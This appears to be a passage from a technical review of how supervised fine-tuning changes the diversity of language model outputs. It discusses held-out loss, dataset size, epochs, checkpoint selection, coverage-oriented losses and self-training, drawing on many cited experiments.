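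Those runs differ in learning rate, number of updates and amount of data. A higher learning rate or a longer run moves the model's parameters further from their pretrained values. This could improve the fit to Tulu 3 and, separately, erase some of what the model learned in pretraining. Likelihood and diversity would then be correlated because both depend on how far the parameters moved, even if the range of stories in Tulu 3 made no difference.

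The annotation-anchored models are evidence against the simplest version of this alternative, that more training and a better fit reduce diversity in every model. These models write a short list of topics, places and other features before each response, and fine-tuning does not train them on the content of that list. For them, higher likelihood went with more varied stories, so it seems to matter whether fine-tuning changes the model's choice of subject. The comparison is imperfect because these models also had different pretraining. Springer and colleagues also don't specify whether the likelihood of a response takes its list of features into account.

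Incoherent stories may also contribute to the correlation, because the judge labels them too. A model that has learned little from fine-tuning may still produce some. As the fit improves, incoherent stories become rarer and the entropy falls, even if the model tells as many kinds of coherent story as before. Plotting likelihood against diversity for coherent stories only would show how much of the correlation remains.

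In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) instead attribute the narrowness mostly to the base model. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction examples and 30 examples of metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. When they then asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, one image was clearly the most common for four of the five. The model could not have learned to favor these images from the 30 metaphor examples, because the researchers had excluded the images from that set.

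They next added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. The model did not learn implausible metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich", from a single example, and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It did learn the implausible metaphor about time when the data repeated it five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but does not introduce new ones.

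A model that has learned the instruction format better would have a higher likelihood on Tulu 3 and express its existing preferences more consistently, which would produce the same correlation. But the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, where a pattern may appear in thousands of examples. The result with five to seven copies suggests that models do learn repeated patterns, even implausible ones.

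Labelling the places, names and genres in Tulu 3's stories would be one way to decide between the two explanations. If the data are responsible, fine-tuned models should favour the same ones in roughly the same proportions. Springer and colleagues don't report this comparison or the semantic entropy of the Tulu 3 stories, so their premise that the data are narrow is an inference. Their separate experiment, which used stories on a controlled number of topics, is stronger evidence for their explanation than the correlation is.

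### Where the relationship changes sign

Few researchers have directly compared held-out loss with output diversity, and those who came close didn't all find the same relationship.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from the social surveys, where Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning made overly uniform models more varied. Each survey question has a short list of answers, so they could compare a model's probability for each answer with the proportion of people who chose it. The median KL divergence fell in all twelve combinations of model and survey, from 0.29–8.2 nats before fine-tuning to 0.01–0.05 nats after training on all the data. For three of the four models, this better fit came with more diversity.

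The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, had about the right amount of diversity both before and after training, although its fit also improved. The results also held for people whose answers were not used in training or in measuring validation loss. For them, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was between 1.03 and 1.08 after full training.

The two studies are compatible because their models differed in diversity at the start. Springer and colleagues started from base models with very varied outputs, while most of the models in the survey experiments initially gave less varied answers than the population they had to imitate.

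The relationship between loss and diversity also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama models fine-tuned on text from several other language models predicted human-written text better than those fine-tuned on text from just one. Their outputs also had a wider range of perplexities under the original Llama models. This range is only a rough indication of diversity, but here lower loss seems to accompany more variety. The held-out text came from people and not from the fine-tuning data, so a model could not lower its loss simply by learning patterns specific to its source models.

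Overfitting can also reverse the relationship, raising held-out loss while reducing diversity. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* compares the same model after three and ten epochs of training on mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but perplexity on the reference solutions was about four and a half times as high after ten epochs. The later model was also less likely to find a correct answer in three or more attempts, which suggests that its attempts were more alike. Springer and colleagues avoided most of this effect by stopping after one epoch.

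### Choosing a model by validation loss

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep one. Springer and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0008 and kept the version with the lowest validation perplexity. If their correlation holds among these three versions, they kept the least diverse one. They don't report diversity for each learning rate, so the loss of diversity could be anywhere from negligible to substantial. For their own annotation-anchored models, lower perplexity correlates with higher diversity, so the same rule would tend to select a more diverse version. Part of their method's advantage could therefore come from how they chose which versions to keep.

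*The Coverage Principle* describes an experiment in which the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with the lowest loss was not the best at finding a correct path in many attempts. A small model learned to find paths through two classes of graph, one more common in the data than the other. The task was artificial, so the researchers knew the true distribution and could calculate the KL divergence from it exactly. The divergence fell throughout training, but in the second half the model began to give very low probability to many correct paths. It lacked the capacity or data to fit both classes well, so it lowered its average loss by improving on the common class at the expense of the rare one. This loss of coverage on one kind of prompt differs from narrowing on a single prompt, but an average can hide either.

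The researchers propose choosing between checkpoints by a tournament instead. They compare each checkpoint with every other and measure the share of held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its largest such share, and the lowest score wins. Suppose checkpoint A gives nine common responses a probability of 0.10 each and a rare one 0.05, while checkpoint B gives the common responses 0.16 each and the rare one 0.001. B has the lower loss, at 3.38 bits per response against 3.42. But A gives the rare response 50 times as much probability as B does, while B gives the common ones only 1.6 times as much as A does, so A wins when N is 16.

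Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy instead of validation loss isn't necessarily better for diversity. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained AI agents on a stronger model's demonstrations. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that answered the most questions correctly always came from the third epoch or later. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* found a similar gap with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The checkpoint chosen by validation perplexity came from the second epoch, and the one chosen by validation accuracy came from the ninth. The later checkpoint scored higher on familiar kinds of problem (53.0% against 51.7%) but lower on unfamiliar kinds (67.9% against 70.6%). The researchers suggest choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose validation perplexity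 is still acceptable.

When a run lasts many epochs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can protect diversity, because it excludes the checkpoints that have memorised the most. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives a practical reason to do this before reinforcement learning. Extra epochs of SFT improved scores at first but also raised held-out loss, and models with higher held-out loss gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed. The correlation between likelihood and lower diversity is a concern earlier in training, among models that have not yet overfitted, because the one with the lowest loss may be the one that has most fully adopted the data's narrow range.

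Other common selection rules don't address this problem either. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares validation loss with two alternatives, the accuracy of each checkpoint's answers and how often those answers agree with the other checkpoints'. Both alternatives use a single answer per prompt, so a model that can give twenty good answers scores no higher than a model that can give only one. A developer who wants varied outputs has to draw several samples per prompt from each checkpoint and measure their diversity alongside the loss.

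## Does a larger fine-tuning dataset reduce diversity?

Springer and colleagues found that with standard SFT, the more examples they trained on, the lower the semantic entropy of the stories their models wrote. One might expect the opposite, since a large sample of stories usually contains more kinds of story than a small sample from the same source. Their largest dataset was the full Tulu 3 mixture, with about 940,000 examples.

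They had predicted this drop in diversity from their explanation of narrowing, since a model trained on more examples fits the data more closely. They report the same trend at every model size they tried. Annotation-anchored models instead produced more varied stories when trained on more examples.

Klypa and Cherednichenko, by contrast, write that fine-tuning on small, curated datasets often makes a model overfit the dominant patterns and neglect the rare ones. If so, more data should make the outputs more varied. But a larger dataset can reduce diversity in some cases, because the effect of dataset size depends on how long the model trains on each example.

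### How small and large datasets can both narrow outputs

In the earlier story example, the base model uses eight settings equally often, and most of the stories in the source take place in a forest. One developer makes a single pass through the dataset, and each story closes 1% of the remaining gap between the model's proportions and the source's. Another developer repeats the dataset until the model matches the dataset's proportions exactly. The table gives the entropy, in bits, of the settings in each model's stories. The last column is an average over the datasets that random sampling could produce.

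| Stories in the dataset | After a single pass | After copying the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

A larger dataset lowers the entropy after a single pass, because a small one barely changes the base model. If training repeats the data without limit, the effect reverses, because a small dataset leaves out some settings by chance. In both columns, the entropy approaches that of the source, 1.36 bits, as the dataset grows. Springer and colleagues trained for one epoch, which resembles the first column. The warning about small datasets applies to the second column, where the model has had time to memorise them.

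The first column falls only because the source is narrower than the base model. When the source is broader, as in the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, more data can raise the entropy.

The example also suggests a way to test Springer and colleagues' explanation. If larger datasets reduce diversity only by improving the fit, the entropy should level off near that of the stories in the data. If it fell further, something else would have to be causing the drop.

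### What else changes when a dataset grows

A developer can enlarge a dataset by adding new prompts or more responses to existing prompts. Either change also increases the number of gradient updates, the small steps by which training changes a model's parameters, unless the developer trains for fewer epochs.

In one-epoch training, which Springer and colleagues used, a model trained on all of Tulu 3 receives ten times as many updates as one trained on a tenth of it. Extra updates can reduce diversity even without new examples. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2 2B for longer on mathematics, its answers, its sequences of arithmetic steps and the meaning of its solutions all became less varied.

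Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, varied the number of responses per prompt while holding the number of training rows constant. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly released model, to play tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. Each prompt described a board, and one dataset gave a single optimal move for each board while another gave all the optimal moves for the same pool of boards. They then sampled eight moves for each of 200 boards per game. Half of these boards were not in the training data.

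After training on single moves, the models that reasoned before moving were almost deterministic, even on boards with several equally good moves. Training on all the optimal moves gave similar accuracy on the training boards but much higher entropy. So two datasets with the same number of rows can have quite different effects on diversity. The result may not apply fully to stories, since a board has only a few optimal moves and a dataset can list them all.

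More responses per prompt help only if the responses differ. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write five solutions to each programming problem in a set, then fine-tuned it on them. In one version, the model wrote the five solutions independently. In the other, it was shown its earlier solutions and told to write a different one. Each fine-tuning example contained only a problem and a solution, and both versions had the same number of problems and solutions per problem.

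Fine-tuning on independent solutions changed pass@100 on three programming benchmarks by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning on deliberately different solutions raised it by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 points, although pass@1 fell by about 2 to 6 points. Independent solutions already reflect the model's distribution, so fitting them changes it very little. Fithian and colleagues also tried up to ten solutions per problem and found that coverage levelled off between three and seven. Up to that point, a larger dataset seems to have helped, though it also meant more training updates.

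### More examples and more epochs in EvoLM

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples and the number of epochs separately. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, which they had pretrained themselves, on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In the first series of runs, they trained for one epoch on 50,000 to 400,000 examples, in steps of 50,000. In the second, they trained on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Every run completed its own learning-rate schedule, so the shorter runs were not checkpoints from the longer ones.

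Accuracy on familiar kinds of mathematics problems rose with every increase in the number of examples, and with more epochs up to about eight. On code, logic, tables and common-sense questions, accuracy fluctuated as the dataset grew and sometimes fell. With more epochs, it peaked at two to four and then declined. Qi and colleagues then trained each model with reinforcement learning. Models that had received more SFT gained less from it, whether the extra SFT came from more examples or more epochs.

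The shrinking gains could be a sign of lost diversity. Reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's different answers to the same problem, so the model learns little if its answers are all alike. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* supports the connection. Among Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned in different ways, pass@64 after SFT had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.75 for pass@1. For Mistral NeMo 12B, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.78.

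But gains would also shrink if SFT had already taught the model most of what reinforcement learning could add. This is quite likely, because *EvoLM* drew the problems for both stages from the same sources. Qi and colleagues blame memorisation, which is plausible for 32 epochs but less so when the model trains on each example only once.

Qi and colleagues did measure pass@16, which depends on diversity but also rises with accuracy. They also measured the share of correct answers among the 16 attempts, counting only problems that the model solved at least once. In their reinforcement learning experiments, this share kept rising after four epochs while pass@16 fell, a clear sign that the models were becoming more consistent on some problems and no longer solving others. They don't report this pattern in the SFT runs. *EvoLM* is therefore good evidence that more examples and more epochs both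 leave less for reinforcement learning to improve, but weak evidence about whether either reduces diversity.

The added examples may also contribute less variety than one would expect from their number. Qi and colleagues took their data from collections that expand two existing sets of problems, GSM8K and MATH, so many of the examples in the larger datasets are probably rewordings of problems in the smaller ones, or new solutions to them.

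The two series contain a matched pair. The runs with four epochs on 100,000 examples and one epoch on 400,000 both process 400,000 examples, so they have the same number of updates if the batch size was the same. Qi and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could sample many solutions per problem from both models and compare their variety without training new ones.

### The same number of updates with fewer examples

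Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing the effect of size alone, in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three base models on long worked solutions, using one example per update and up to 51,200 updates. With the full number of updates, they could train a model on 51,200 different solutions once each, on 400 solutions 128 times each, or on combinations in between. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the next larger one.

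When Olmo 3 7B was trained for more epochs, it had higher loss on held-out solutions and lower next-token entropy. With a fixed number of updates, more epochs mean fewer distinct examples, so this suggests that repeating a small dataset makes a model's predictions more concentrated. However, Kopiczko and colleagues measured entropy at each position in solutions from the dataset, not variation across the model's own answers, which can change independently of that entropy.

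Their coverage results, by contrast, seem to favor smaller datasets, but most of the difference probably has little to do with diversity, because many models trained for a single epoch reached the length limit before giving an answer. After one epoch on 51,200 solutions, Olmo 3 7B solved 40.1% of problems in at least one attempt, averaged over three tests, compared with 73.7% after 32 epochs on 1,600 solutions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it finished 31% of its answers after one epoch on the largest dataset and 99% after 16 epochs on 3,200 solutions. The finished answers were correct about equally often, 43% in the first case and 41% in the second.

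Comparisons between heavily trained models should be less affected by this problem. When Qwen3 8B was trained on half as many examples for 32 epochs instead of 16, its average accuracy changed little, from 37.6% to 36.2%, but its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, dropped from 70.9% to 61.6%. A loss of diversity would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because two of the three tests have only 30 problems each. Olmo 3 7B's coverage also fell by almost five points between 32 and 64 epochs, then partly recovered at 128, while its accuracy hardly changed.

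Moderate repetition may do little harm. In most of the experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, two epochs on half the examples gave better accuracy than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. But in some runs with Llama 3 8B, models trained without repetition scored about 5 points lower on a mathematics test after SFT and about 6 points higher after reinforcement learning. Some of those runs also differed in learning rate, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

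### An experiment that would separate the causes

Few researchers have measured output diversity while varying the size of the fine-tuning dataset. The plot by Springer and colleagues is the most direct test on open-ended writing, and the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues cover surveys and artificial languages. Other studies of dataset size measure performance instead. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compares training sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and finds that larger sets generally give better benchmark scores. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) varies the number of question-and-answer pairs per document from 5 to 25 and finds that more model-written data leads to worse performance.

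A better test could use SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short stories with topic labels. Springer and colleagues have already used it to vary the range of topics at a fixed dataset size. The design below adds two comparisons, with 512 stories per update to match the batch size of the Tulu 3 runs.

| What changes | Stories | Epochs | Updates | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stories | 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 | 100, 10 or 1 | 391 | 48 |
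| Number of updates | 20,000 | 1, 10 or 100 | 39, 391 or 3,906 | 48 |
| Breadth of topics | 200,000 | 1 | 391 | 5, 14 or 48 |

The first row matters most. If larger datasets reduced diversity because of the extra updates, the model trained on 200,000 stories should be at least as varied as the one trained on 2,000, since both receive 391 updates. It could well be more varied, because the other model trains on each story 100 times and may memorise it. If the number of examples itself reduces diversity, the model trained on 200,000 stories should be the least varied of the three. The next-token entropies from Kopiczko and colleagues make the first outcome more likely, though they come from worked solutions rather than stories.

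Every run would need the same peak learning rate, because the learning rate can also narrow a model's outputs. Developers often choose the rate by validation loss for each dataset separately, which would let it vary along with dataset size. Researchers would also need to decide whether the stories share one prompt or each have their own, since repetition should do less damage when they share one. Running the first row both ways would separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the number of responses per prompt.

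If updates are the main cause of the lost diversity, a developer who wants varied outputs could keep the whole dataset and train for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate, though the model would learn the task somewhat less well. If the main cause is the narrow range of the data, stopping early would only delay the loss, and the developer would need broader data. Karouzos and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of training stages but lost diversity at different ones.

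## What happens to diversity as fine-tuning goes on

Checkpoints from a single run show when a model's outputs become less varied and whether its held-out loss is still falling at that point. This helps distinguish a close fit to narrow data from memorisation. Most of the closely studied runs used mathematics problems and lasted several epochs, so they are better suited to detecting memorisation than a close fit to narrow data.

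### An early sighting in grade-school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave one of the earliest reports in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems for 100 epochs. During training, they measured how many test problems the model solved with one guess at temperature 0, and how many it solved at least once in 100 guesses at temperature 0.7.

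The model soon began to overfit, as measured by test loss. Its score with one guess still improved through almost all of training, while its score with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped. Cobbe and colleagues argue that after many passes over the same solutions, the model becomes overconfident and puts too much probability on a few answers, so 100 guesses cover fewer possibilities.

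"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" trains a second model, a verifier, to choose the best of 100 attempted solutions, which can only work if at least one is right. The paper therefore stops fine-tuning the model that writes the solutions after two epochs, because more training would have made its attempts less diverse, even though it would have improved the accuracy of a single attempt. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

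This is a clear case of narrowing during overfitting. A developer who tracked only the single-guess score at temperature 0 would have missed it, because that score depends only on which answer is most likely, not on how probable the other answers are.

### Four epochs on competition problems

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 12,000 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model gave only a final answer, with no working. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

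| Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K | Estimated loss on right answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% | 6.0 |

Pass@1 rose after every epoch, while pass@256 and pass@4K fell. The results were similar for the larger Llama 3 70B, whose pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%, except that its pass@1 fell slightly in the last epoch.

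To explain how this can happen, Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary models on two problems. The first model gives a probability of 1 to the right answer on one problem and to a wrong answer on the other, so it scores 50% however many attempts it makes. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems, so it scores 10% with one attempt but 99% with 44.

The cautious model also has the lower loss, at 3.32 bits per problem. The confident model's loss is infinite because it gives one right answer zero probability. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising pass@1 for a single problem but not for an average over several, although Chen and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. On held-out problems, pass@1 and the loss can therefore rise together, as they did in the GSM8K run.

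Chen and colleagues don't report held-out cross-entropy, and the quantity they call test loss is calculated from coverage. But the coverage figures are enough for a rough estimate. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, it misses that answer in all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, and

−ln p = Σ (1 − p)^k / k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Averaging over problems turns (1 − p)^k into 1 − pass@k, so the average loss on right answers is the sum of (1 − pass@k)/k. The last column of the table adds up the terms as far as 4,000 attempts, interpolating between the reported values. It assumes sampling at temperature 1 and treats all correct forms of an answer as one.

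By this estimate, held-out loss stayed level in the second epoch and then rose. Most of the fall in coverage came while the loss was rising. Pass@256 fell by less than one point in the second epoch and by 20 points over the next two. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the estimated loss rose after every epoch, from 4.8 to 6.0 nats. Overfitting therefore probably caused most of the narrowing in these runs.

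Some of the lost coverage may also have been guesswork. Chen and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. After one epoch, the model solved 30.5% of the problems within 256 attempts and 80.5% within 4,000. Random guesses in that range would be expected to solve about 23% and 98%. After four epochs, the model's figures dropped to 15.2% and 35.8%. On this test, further fine-tuning seems to have narrowed the model's guesses more than it reduced the number of ways the model could solve a problem.

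### Growing confidence and easy problems

Chen and colleagues also measured confidence directly, as the probability that the model gives to its greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token. Across the test problems, this probability rose steadily over the four epochs. Accuracy didn't keep pace, and by the end only a small portion of the answers given with high confidence were right, so the model was overconfident.

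The best level of confidence depends on how many attempts a model gets. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this level, and both fall as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that on some type of problem, a model's top answer is right two thirds of the time and its second answer is right the other third. With one attempt, the model should give the top answer all the probability. With two attempts, it should give that answer 67%, and with ten, 52%.

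A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy on such problems would also give the top answer a probability of 67%, because that is how often the answer is right. Reaching that minimum therefore doesn't make a model overconfident. Chen and colleagues attribute the large drop in the later epochs to a mismatch between cross-entropy and the use of many attempts, but the mismatch is small in this example, and memorisation seems a better explanation.

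Memorisation may not be the whole explanation, however. Chen and colleagues calculated, 11% and 86% of the way through the first epoch, how a small update on problems the model had not yet seen would affect its coverage of the test set over 256 attempts. Problems of every difficulty level would have raised coverage at the earlier point, but by the later one the second-easiest level no longer helped and the easiest would have lowered it.

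The model could not have memorised these problems. It was already fairly confident on easy ones, so an update on them may mainly have raised its confidence in general, including on harder problems where its top answer was wrong. But this effect was calculated for a single small step. Problems at the other levels still helped, so overall coverage may well have been rising at the time.

The best evidence of narrowing without overfitting still comes from Springer and colleagues, who found that higher held-out likelihood was associated with less varied stories across different training durations. But they didn't follow a single run from start to finish. Saving ten checkpoints during the first epoch and measuring held-out loss and diversity at each would fill this gap with fairly little compute.

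### Training for many attempts

If a developer plans to draw many samples per problem, there is little point in making the model ever more certain of answers it would find anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a different loss, which they call direct coverage optimization:

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and N is the planned number of attempts. The expression inside the logarithm is the model's pass@N on that example. With N = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. A larger N keeps the direction of each example's cross-entropy update but multiplies the update by a factor that shrinks as p grows. For N = 256, this factor is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01, and practically zero when p is 0.1.

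After four epochs, the model trained with N = 256 was much less confident in its greedy answers than the one trained with cross-entropy. It solved more problems than the cross-entropy model when allowed many attempts, but fewer when allowed only a few. Coverage over a given number of attempts was highest when the N in the loss was close to that number. Chen and colleagues also replaced any example whose factor fell below 0.3 with a new one, so part of the benefit could come from training on harder problems.

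The effect was much weaker when the model learned from full worked solutions. With cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop not much larger than the standard errors. The model's confidence in its most common answer also grew much less than when it answered directly. This limit on the original finding matters because current models usually reason before they answer.

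The new loss still helped in this setting. After five epochs, its pass@64 was 64.3%, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy. It also required extra computation, because many different solutions can lead to the same answer and Chen and colleagues had to estimate p by sampling 64 solutions per example. They reckon this sampling takes about ten times as much computation as the training step itself.

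They also tried a version of the loss on formal theorem proving, where a model proposes one proof step at a time and software checks it. A small model trained with cross-entropy proved 37.4% of the theorems in the MiniF2F test set within 4,000 attempts, and the best model trained with the new loss proved 39.5%. Pooling the attempts of five models, each trained with a different setting, raised the share to 43.6%. The cross-entropy model reached only 39.5% with the same total number of attempts, so models trained to different levels of confidence evidently proved different theorems.

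*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) repeated the test with direct answers on another model, Mistral 7B Instruct. The model was first trained for two epochs with cross-entropy, then trained further with different losses. Pass@64 was 67.6% with the coverage loss (N = 64) and 59.8% with cross-entropy, while pass@1 was 13.5% with the coverage loss and 15.8% with cross-entropy. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the gain in pass@64 is more certain than the drop in pass@1.

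Ousherovitch and Tewari extend the idea to majority voting, in which a system samples many answers and returns the most common one. An answer with a probability of 0.35 will usually win if the next most likely answer has a probability of 0.1, so making the model more certain of it does little to change the vote. A loss designed for voting raised accuracy over 64 samples from 23.9% to at most 26.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

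### Averaging early and late weights

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can still reduce coverage if it continues long enough. Dang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH, then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

Gemma's answers, arithmetic steps and meaning all became less varied over this same run, so the model was probably converging on a single way of solving each problem.

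Dang and colleagues don't report validation loss, so we can't tell directly whether their model was overfitting, but it probably was for much of the run. The training problems were rephrasings of a smaller set of originals, so over ten epochs the model would have trained on some version of many originals well over ten times. Cobbe and colleagues trained a different model on the same original problems and saw overfitting begin early.

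Their own explanation also involves memorisation. It starts with a simple linear classifier that already classifies every training example correctly. Further training can reduce its loss only by making it more confident, so its probabilities move towards 0 and 1. On test examples, it becomes equally confident in its mistakes. In a simulation, such a classifier's pass@1 kept improving while its pass@k fell.

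Dang and colleagues found the same split in Gemma. As training continued, it came to solve more of the test problems almost every time and others almost never. They relate this to coverage with a formula. If ρ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2)

Fine-tuning lowers the average error rate, which they call the bias, and this raises the limit on pass@k. But it also increases the variance between problems, which lowers the limit.

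The formula is exact for two attempts but becomes loose for more. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the formula's upper limit is 50% for two attempts and 97% for ten. The model actually scores 50% in both cases. The formula is useful for describing the trade-off between accuracy and variety, but it can't predict how far coverage will fall.

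To restore diversity, Dang and colleagues average the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of two checkpoints from the same run, one from the end of the first epoch and one from later. The averaged model recovered almost all the lost coverage and had a higher pass@1 than the later checkpoint. On 500 MATH problems, it scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the final Gemma checkpoint when a majority vote or a scoring model chose among many attempts.

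This is further evidence that the later checkpoints were overfitted. If they had lost variety only because they became more accurate, moving back towards an early checkpoint should have reduced accuracy. Stopping early did trade accuracy for variety, since the checkpoints with the best coverage had a lower pass@1. Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied but less accurate on average, and none of the temperatures tested, from 0.7 to 1.6, brought the ordinary checkpoints up to the coverage of the final averaged model.

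The models could still produce some of the missing answers, but ordinary sampling wasted many attempts on repeated ones. In one comparison, two ordinary samples included a right answer 57% of the time, whereas a model's two most probable distinct answers included one 76% of the time. For four attempts, the figures were 67% and 83%.

Reinforcement learning after SFT doesn't necessarily restore the variety. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which several answers earn the same reward and one earns nothing. Without a penalty for moving away from the initial model, training eventually puts all the probability on one of the good answers. With the penalty, if training converges, the good answers keep their initial proportions relative to one another. In their experiments, reinforcement learning worked better when started from an averaged model than from either the last SFT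 checkpoint or an earlier one with better coverage.

The loss of coverage was milder on a broader dataset. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, which pairs questions in mathematics, science and programming with long answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The share of distinct answers still fell, but pass@16 and pass@32 kept rising, though more slowly, while pass@1 rose at a steady rate.

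Several differences could explain the milder result. The model was larger, the run was shorter, and the long answers gave attempts more chances to diverge. The model had also been through post-training before the run began, so it may have had less variety to lose. With only 30 test problems, a small drop in coverage would have been hard to detect. But the result shows that a model's answers can become more alike while the number of problems it can solve keeps growing.

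### Repeated self-training

Narrowing can also build up over several rounds of training if a model learns from its own outputs. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had base models from the Qwen 1.5 family write many solutions to GSM8K problems, judge which were correct, and train on the ones they accepted. The improved model then repeated the process. Most of the benefit was gone after two or three rounds, for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

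Song and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose from round to round when k was small and fell when k was large. The fall disappeared when they replaced the model's own judgement with the true answers. Pass@k at large k fell again when the judge was the 72-billion-parameter model, which is more capable but still makes mistakes. They conclude that on some problems, the smaller model was settling on a wrong answer that the judge kept accepting.

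A small bias in the judging is enough to cause this. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions to a problem reach the right answer and 90% reach the same wrong one, and the judge accepts 50% of the right solutions and 60% of the wrong ones. If the model fits the accepted solutions perfectly each round, its share of right answers drops to 8.5% after one round and 1.8% after ten. If the judge could check solutions against the true answer, that share would rise to 100% after one round.

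The narrowing in this example happens without overfitting, because the model fits its training data perfectly in each round but those data contain fewer right answers than in the round before. The sampling settings can narrow the data too. Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7. If that temperature applied to whole answers, an answer that a model gave 80% of the time at temperature 1 would make up about 88% of its samples. If a model then fitted those samples perfectly, the same answer would make up about 94% of the next round's data.

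Song and colleagues' experiment with true answers shows that accurate checking protects coverage, but it doesn't show that accurate checking protects diversity in general, because they didn't count distinct methods.

Later work suggests that much of the change can happen in the first round. *No Model Required* (2026) follows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through six generations of fine-tuning and scores each document by how unpredictable it is to a language model. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.17 before fine-tuning to about 0.13 after one generation of fine-tuning on only 40 documents. The documents had become about equally predictable, though their content could still differ. The scores were then too similar to rank the documents, so keeping only the least predictable ones for the next round no longer worked as a safeguard.

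## Experiments that change how varied the training data is

The most direct test of the data-breadth explanation is to change only how varied the training data is. If maximum-likelihood training narrowed outputs by itself, models trained on broad and narrow data would lose about the same amount of diversity. If training only moves a model towards its data, broader data should give more varied outputs, and data more varied than the model's original outputs should make its outputs more diverse than they were before training.

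### Stories on 5, 14 or 48 topics

Springer and colleagues used SimpleStories for this test, a collection of stories written by GPT-4o-mini. Each story has a topic label, such as gardens, pirates or time travel. It also has a persona label for the kind of author it is meant to have, such as a hopeless romantic, a pedant or a powerful leader.

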